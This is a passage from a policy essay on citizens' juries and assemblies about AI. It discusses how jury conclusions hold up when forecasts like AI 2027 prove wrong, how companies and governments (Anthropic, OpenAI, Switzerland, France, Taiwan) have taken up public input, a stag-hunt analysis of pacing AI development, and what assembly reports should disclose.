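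At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the leap to superintelligence would start in late 2027 instead of January 2027, because the 21 months from publication to that date would become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65). The end of the leap, originally 33 months after publication, would move to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

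Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have also changed direction. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group, reports that during 2025 the two pushed back their forecasts of when AI would be able to match the best human programmers. In early 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier again.

By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, but people still supervised the work. The most dramatic part of *AI 2027* is set in 2027, so it has neither come true nor failed. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected that it would still be unclear at this point whether the leap in the scenario would begin that year.

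### What survives a wrong scenario

Suppose a jury read "Plateau" in October 2025, including the two endings CFG wrote for it. In one, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available AI model and attack small businesses, which then have to buy protection from AI companies. In the other, progress is slow enough for most people to adapt. The jury concluded that companies should help pay for damage done with the models they release, and that the government could wait until 2029 to start retraining workers.

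The first conclusion still makes sense although "Plateau" got the pace of AI wrong, because it expresses a view about responsibility that would apply to a powerful model as much as to a weak one. The second conclusion depends on the forecast. If a retraining programme takes three years to set up and jobs start to disappear in 2032, the government should begin in 2029. If jobs start to disappear in 2028, it should have begun in 2025, and the jurors' timetable would be four years too late even though they could care just as much about the workers. A jury that had read *AI 2027* instead might have demanded emergency measures within months.

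Juries can keep some judgements of urgency from becoming obsolete by tying them to events instead of dates. "Have the programme ready before AI can do most office work" remains useful advice no matter when that happens, though officials need their own forecast to know when to start.

Rankings can fail too, if the scenario misstated how much was at stake. A jury might put privacy above medical convenience because, in its scenario, sharing health records with an AI system only saves people a trip to the doctor. If the real system detects cancers years earlier, the same jurors might gladly share their records. Their values needn't have changed, because they were never asked to weigh privacy against that much benefit. A report that records "we would share our records to prevent a death, but not to avoid a trip to the doctor" will last longer than one that only ranks privacy first.

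Other failures are harder to guard against. The technology may change people's moral standards, as technomoral scenarios assume, or jurors may have built their preferences so completely around the story that those preferences mean little without it.

Organisers could make a jury's report easier to reuse by listing the predictions behind each recommendation. The independent *AI 2027 tracker* gives every prediction in the AI 2027 scenario its own page, with evidence for and against it and a status such as "on track" or "behind". Jury organisers could keep a much shorter list and call the jurors back when an important prediction fails.

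Such a meeting would also be a good experiment. Before it began, the organisers would tell a random half of the jurors how the scenario had turned out, then privately ask all the jurors to rank their concerns again and say how soon the government should act. If knowing the outcome changed only the jurors' views on timing, officials could keep using the ranking. If it changed the ranking too, officials would need to ask the jury again before relying on its ranking or its timing.

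## What AI policy has done with the results, and what they can support

A jury's conclusions may hold even if the scenario it considered was wrong, but they may still change nothing if nobody with power acts on them. Uptake is what an authority or company does with a mini-public's conclusions, and it is easy to overstate. A minister who accepts a report at a ceremony has received it, but may never reply to it or change a decision because of it, and even a changed decision may have no measurable effect.

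The table separates these stages for six exercises whose results were published or reached someone. None centred on a scenario about advanced AI, so they show what tends to happen to public conclusions in general.

| Exercise | Reply | Changed decision | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | Anthropic ran the project itself | A research model, but not the 2026 constitution | Less biased answers in some areas |
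| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Yes, with reasons | Some changes to its rules for models | None reported |
| Meta's forums, 2022 to 2024 | Published findings | None that outsiders can trace | None reported |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | No official reply apparent | None apparent | None reported |
| French climate convention, 2019 to 2020 | Yes, from the president and ministers | Yes, but how many is disputed | Hard to isolate |
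| Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts, 2024 | Yes | Support for legislation | Far fewer such adverts, by one organiser's account |

People who might take part care whether their views will have any effect. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs online consultations about AI, asked about 1,040 people what stopped them from having a say in community decisions. Nearly half (48.7 per cent) said one of the main reasons was that their view would not change anything.

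### Companies that asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore reports that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model, which followed principles written at Anthropic. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. Few of these projects can offer a measured effect. But this one compared a single public set of principles with a single internal set, so the improvement may have come from the wording of a few principles rather than from who chose them.

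Anthropic did not make a regular practice of giving the public a say in its model's rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model, Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but answering those questions did not give users a say in the rules.

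OpenAI connected public input more directly to its actual rules, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

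The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, ranking the answers at random would have scored about 50 per cent. The ranking model had also been trained on data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI then adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It therefore responded to the participants' judgments and changed some of its decisions, and it published its data so that others could check the first step. But OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. It also chose the prompts, and participants judged each one in isolation. They could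 say they would allow erotic writing, for example, without having to consider how allowing it might affect children.

Meta's participants, unlike those in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects, discussed the questions with each other in small groups. Its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and was followed by the two forums on generative AI. Meta published what participants thought, but there appears to be no public account linking their conclusions to changes in its products. The same is true of the 2025 forum on AI agents that Meta held with Microsoft and four other companies. Product teams may have used the findings without saying so, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

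In all these projects, the company that asked the public also decided what to do with the answers. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that one speaker asked whether such exercises can ever be genuine oversight or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking", though the speaker also considered them useful building blocks. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI have become. One simple test is whether public input ever leads the company to do something it would rather not do. OpenAI comes closest to passing, but it says that changes are less likely the higher a rule stands in its hierarchy, so the public has had the most influence on rules the company was least opposed to changing.

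### Governments that received a report, or didn't

A university organised the Swiss assembly on AI, and the EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz funded it. It had no government sponsor. The EPFL AI Center presents the assembly's 20 proposals as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection, and the participants offered them "in the hope that they will be well received". Nobody had promised to respond to them, and the federal government doesn't appear to have published a formal response. In *AI, good servant, bad master*, the EPFL AI Center says it looks forward to repeating the exercise across Switzerland.

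Swiss policy may still end up resembling what the assembly asked for, but that wouldn't show that the assembly influenced it, because the government was already working on similar measures. The assembly proposed a federal office for AI in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026* reports that two months earlier the government had said it would look into expanding a federal office to coordinate AI. A federal bill on AI was also under way, and is due for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*. The bill covers transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, which overlap with the assembly's concerns, because its purpose is to put a Council of Europe treaty into Swiss law. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre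 2025* shows that the office held its own participatory workshop on that treaty five days before the assembly first met.

A Swiss citizens' assembly on health had a more direct route to policymakers than the AI assembly. Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau's *Citizen assembly supports the introduction of a federal health law* explains that its members were to hand their report to the responsible federal minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, at a closing event. This arrangement guaranteed only that the report would reach the government, but the AI assembly had no such guarantee. The Belgian federal government was more directly involved, organising a citizens' panel on AI over three weekends during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024.

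The most striking claim of success comes from Taiwan, where in 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about online scam adverts, many of which used AI to impersonate well-known people. Tang, who helped to convene the exercise, says that 447 people then deliberated online in groups of ten, and that an idea went forward only if the person proposing it persuaded the other nine. An AI system combined the proposals from the 44 groups into one package, which 85 per cent of participants agreed with and the rest said they could live with. Tang adds that several parties supported legislation and that impersonation adverts fell by 94 per cent within a year.

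If that account is right, Taiwan's assembly reached all four stages. The fall in adverts doesn't show how much the assembly contributed, though, because scams were already a public scandal and legislators might have acted anyway. Taiwan's participants also had advantages that a jury on advanced AI would lack, since they had all seen the adverts and anyone could count how many were left a year later.

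### Why nobody agrees on what the French convention achieved

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known attempt to turn a mini-public's conclusions into national law. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

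In June 2020, Macron accepted all but three of the convention's proposals, or 98 per cent. In spring 2021, the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10 per cent unchanged, adopted another 37 per cent in changed or weakened form, and rejected the other 53 per cent. The convention's success rate is therefore 98, 47 or 10 per cent, depending on whether a proposal counts when the president accepts it, when some version of it becomes policy, or only when it becomes policy unchanged.

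Domestic flights show how much depends on the middle category. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. A minister can say that the government banned short flights as the citizens asked, and a member of the convention can say that most of the flights they wanted to end are still allowed.

Counting proposals also treats them as equally important. The convention proposed requiring owners to thoroughly renovate badly insulated buildings by 2040. This would probably have saved far more carbon than most of its other proposals, but the law included much narrower rules. A government could adopt a hundred small proposals, reject the ten largest, and report a success rate above 90 per cent. Weighting each proposal by the emissions it would save gives a better figure, but modellers disagree about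 how large those savings would be.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the convention. Ministers would probably have done some of these things anyway, as in Switzerland. French emissions have fallen since 2020, but the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis also reduced them. In February 2021, the members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

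The promise of "no filter" probably made that disappointment worse, but it also made it possible to hold the government to account, because journalists could compare what Macron had publicly promised with what he did. Nobody can make that comparison for the Swiss assembly on AI.

### A campaign for a place at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is seeking a promise of that kind from the United Nations. The UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to such talks. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It launched a white paper at the Geneva events and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of July. So far, the UN has not publicly committed to replying to citizens' conclusions.

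Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* argued in March 2025 that there had been many experiments in citizen deliberation on AI but little strategy for changing who holds power. The Citizens' Track partly addresses this because it starts with the institution it is meant to influence. But it hasn't yet produced conclusions from a large deliberation for the UN to accept or reject.

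AI policy work has begun to test how local groups might contribute. In *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, Davies describes an hour with about 30 members of a Women's Institute in an English village. He spent five minutes on five possible futures, including artificial general intelligence, a burst AI bubble and a jobs crisis. For each future, he tended to give the fear first and then the hope, because he didn't want to leave people frightened. One participant told him afterwards that this had made AI sound too positive. After the presentation, he asked small groups to imagine "protopian" futures, meaning ones with gradual improvements. Some participants felt that he was pushing them to engage with AI when they might have wanted to refuse it.

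Davies openly acknowledges these problems. The session in the village hall was meant to gather messages for the Citizens' Track, and 15 of the 31 people handed in a card. If the UN receives thousands of such cards, readers will need to know that the people who wrote these 15 had just heard five futures, in an order that always ended with a hopeful one.

### What 1,041 people wanted from AI wealth

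The Collective Intelligence Project, with the Windfall Trust, has also asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economy that advanced AI might create. Participants could give their own views and vote on other people's. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that when participants chose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks, 52 per cent preferred one with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with a guaranteed income. Those who preferred jobs often said that work gives people purpose and company.

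The wording of these two short scenarios may have affected the choice. One described jobs with shorter hours and better conditions. The other described a society in which people had an income and "work is no longer central", but not what they would do all day. Only 26.6 per cent of participants said that their present job met their own definition of a good one, so the majority chose better jobs than most of them have. If the second scenario had mentioned clubs, studies and time with grandchildren, the gap might have been narrower.

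Another pair of answers looks contradictory. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people and only 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them, which fits the 56 per cent who said they distrusted their government. People may also expect a local council to run a clinic better than a global fund could. Whatever the explanation, a politician could quote either answer alone to support a policy almost opposite to the one the other answer suggests.

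The answers about *why* to share the wealth may be more useful. Forty-six per cent said people should share AI's benefits because AI draws on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent said companies had trained AI on people's data without consent. These reasons lead to different policies, since compensation would go to people who lose their jobs, while the shared-knowledge argument supports paying everyone. Sixty-four per cent said a fund should start with the poorest regions, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty.

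The project warns that it was "not a nationally representative opinion poll". It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more comfortable online than the world's population. With 1,041 people in 64 countries, the average is about 16 per country, so the results can suggest regional patterns, but a government can't use them to learn what its own citizens want. Participants also didn't question experts or discuss the subject face to face over several days, as members of a citizens' assembly would.

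### The stag hunt and the credible witness

If it worked, the assembly that Landemore and Tang proposed in September 2026 would have far more influence than any of these exercises. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower improvement in the most powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the race among American companies is linked to the race between the United States and China. Whenever someone proposes binding rules in America, opponents reply that China would win.

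People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

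Some invented scores show how this works for two AI companies. Pacing means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe.

| A company's choice | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 6*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Pacing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half, even if nobody punishes racing. It is harder to be that confident when there are more companies. If each of four rivals has a 90 per cent chance of pacing, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

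Raising *p* takes assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems much as employees do, which would help with verification. But the companies themselves engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang want their independent global assembly to be the witness.

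Their argument depends on the score of 3 for racing alone in the table. Suppose that being the only company to race is worth 10 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 70 per cent values racing alone at 3 on average. A company that puts it at 30 per cent values racing alone at 7, which is more than the 6 it would get if both companies paced. For that company the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would race even if a witness convinced it that its rival would pace. With these scores, racing alone is worth more than pacing together to any company that puts the chance of disaster below 40 per cent. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on a forecast of how dangerous advanced AI is and partly on a judgement about how much winning is worth.

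Another objection to the proposal is that the assembly would lack a mandate. Nobody would have elected it, and the two governments that matter most haven't agreed to listen to it. Both would also have to believe that nobody had pressured the members from either country. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls that asked different questions. In each, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, yet the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. It isn't obvious why a government unmoved by its own voters would defer to a few hundred people from around the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related criticism of research on mini-publics in general, arguing for more attention to enduring democratic publics than to temporary ones.

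Assemblies may also lack expertise. Xiyue's *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* doubts that they have the time or specialist knowledge to diagnose technical failures. An assembly that vouches for a company's restraint would have to rely on evaluators, but it could still add something by choosing them and setting the thresholds in place of the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a less demanding design, an American council that includes 100 representative people on two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three AI constitutions from a pool that others had drafted, so the drafters would determine the citizens' options.

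Enforcement may be the most serious problem. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that banking regulators have an effect only because governments back them with serious penalties. He was criticising Amodei's plan rather than the assembly, but his point applies at least as much to a body designed to be independent of governments. Landemore and Tang can reply that a stag hunt needs assurance, not coercion. That is true if every important player prefers mutual cooperation, but a player that doesn't can ignore the assembly.

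In her August essay, Landemore suggested how a global AI constitution written with the public might gain force without a court. She compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day but which has gained weight over decades. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. This would put real pressure on them, but governments and companies would have to apply it. She also thought there might not be time for a full global assembly, which takes years to convene, and the AI race may be decided before then. She therefore proposed starting with an online consultation run through the companies' own AI systems, followed by live online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies.

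### What each kind of conclusion can bear

A mini-public can be useful to someone who has to settle the pace of AI, even if it doesn't settle the question itself. How much weight to give its report depends on the kind of statement in it.

A ranking of values can help officials choose between policies they are already considering. If a well-recruited assembly ranks common inheritance above compensation, a ministry has a reason to prefer a payment to everyone over one limited to redundant workers. The ministry can't work out from the ranking how large the payment should be. The ranking is also of little use if the assembly never had to give up one value for another, because almost everyone will rank fairness, safety and privacy highly when they can have all three.

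Red lines are rules about what AI must never do. Many are vague, though they appeal to lawmakers because they sound clear. The Swiss participants didn't want AI to make decisions in their place, and a regulator would have to ask whether that covers a spam filter or a car's emergency brake. Support for a red line is also less reliable if people didn't consider what they would give up by drawing it. In its dialogue on democracy, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Because people were asked to assume AI's main advantage, their answers don't depend on doubts about its accuracy. These two red lines would be good candidates for a national assembly to examine in depth.

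Conditional rules, such as "if systems can do X, then Y", suit advanced AI best, since they don't require anyone to know when systems will be able to do X. A jury might say that if a model can copy itself to other computers without help, its developer must have an outside body approve each release. The rule needs a test for X, someone to run it, and someone with the power to carry out Y. It should also cover doubtful results. If a test misses one in five models that have the ability, a jury that is very concerned about the danger may want developers to assume the model has the ability when evaluators disagree.

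Lay participants' forecasts shouldn't be treated as evidence of what will happen. In the dialogue on AI wealth, 40 per cent of people expected AI to automate their own jobs within ten years. A government can learn something from this about how secure people feel, and perhaps how willing they would be to retrain, but not about how many jobs will be lost.

Detailed policy proposals need the most support. The French convention could propose a four-hour threshold for train journeys because its members had nine months, lawyers to help with drafting, and existing train timetables. A jury designing a licensing system for machines that don't exist has no equivalent facts to work from. Its proposals may still contain good ideas, and officials should treat them as options to cost and test. If officials later reject the details, they may still owe the jury an explanation of how they will serve the proposals'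 purpose.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these conclusions only if they know how the organisers obtained them. The Swiss report documents much of this well. It names its funders and reports that volunteers were more educated than the people who answered its survey (49.2 per cent of volunteers had been to university, against 44 per cent of respondents) and less often on the political right. It also gives the results of an exit questionnaire that 39 of the 40 members completed, in which they rated the organisers' neutrality highly. But it doesn't give the number of votes for each proposal, so readers can't tell whether a recommendation was unanimous or passed by 21 votes to 19.

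An exercise that uses an imagined future has more to explain.

| What to publish | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| The full scenario, with images and the facilitators' script | Whether a recommendation answers a detail that the writer put in |
| Who wrote it, who paid, and who could change the final report | Whether someone with a stake in the outcome chose the future |
| The alternatives shown, their order, and any that the organisers rejected | Whether participants could choose a better, worse or AI-free future |
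| Votes, minority views and reasons | Whether people agreed, or only agreed to live with the result |
| Numbers invited, accepted, present each day and at the final vote | Whether those who disliked the exercise had left |

The script belongs on the list because a published set of slides from the village hall session would have shown five futures, with hopes and fears for each, but not the order in which Davies told them. Davies found the same limit when he tried to record the session as data. A list of activities captured only a small part of what people had learned.

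Whoever commissions an exercise should also publish information before and after it. A ministry could first state what it already plans to do, which decisions are still open, and by what date it will answer each recommendation. Afterwards, it could mark each recommendation as adopted, changed, postponed or rejected, give a reason, and let the participants say whether the changed ones still reflect what they meant. If the Swiss government had done this in October 2025, anyone could now see whether the idea for a new federal AI office came from the citizens or the government.
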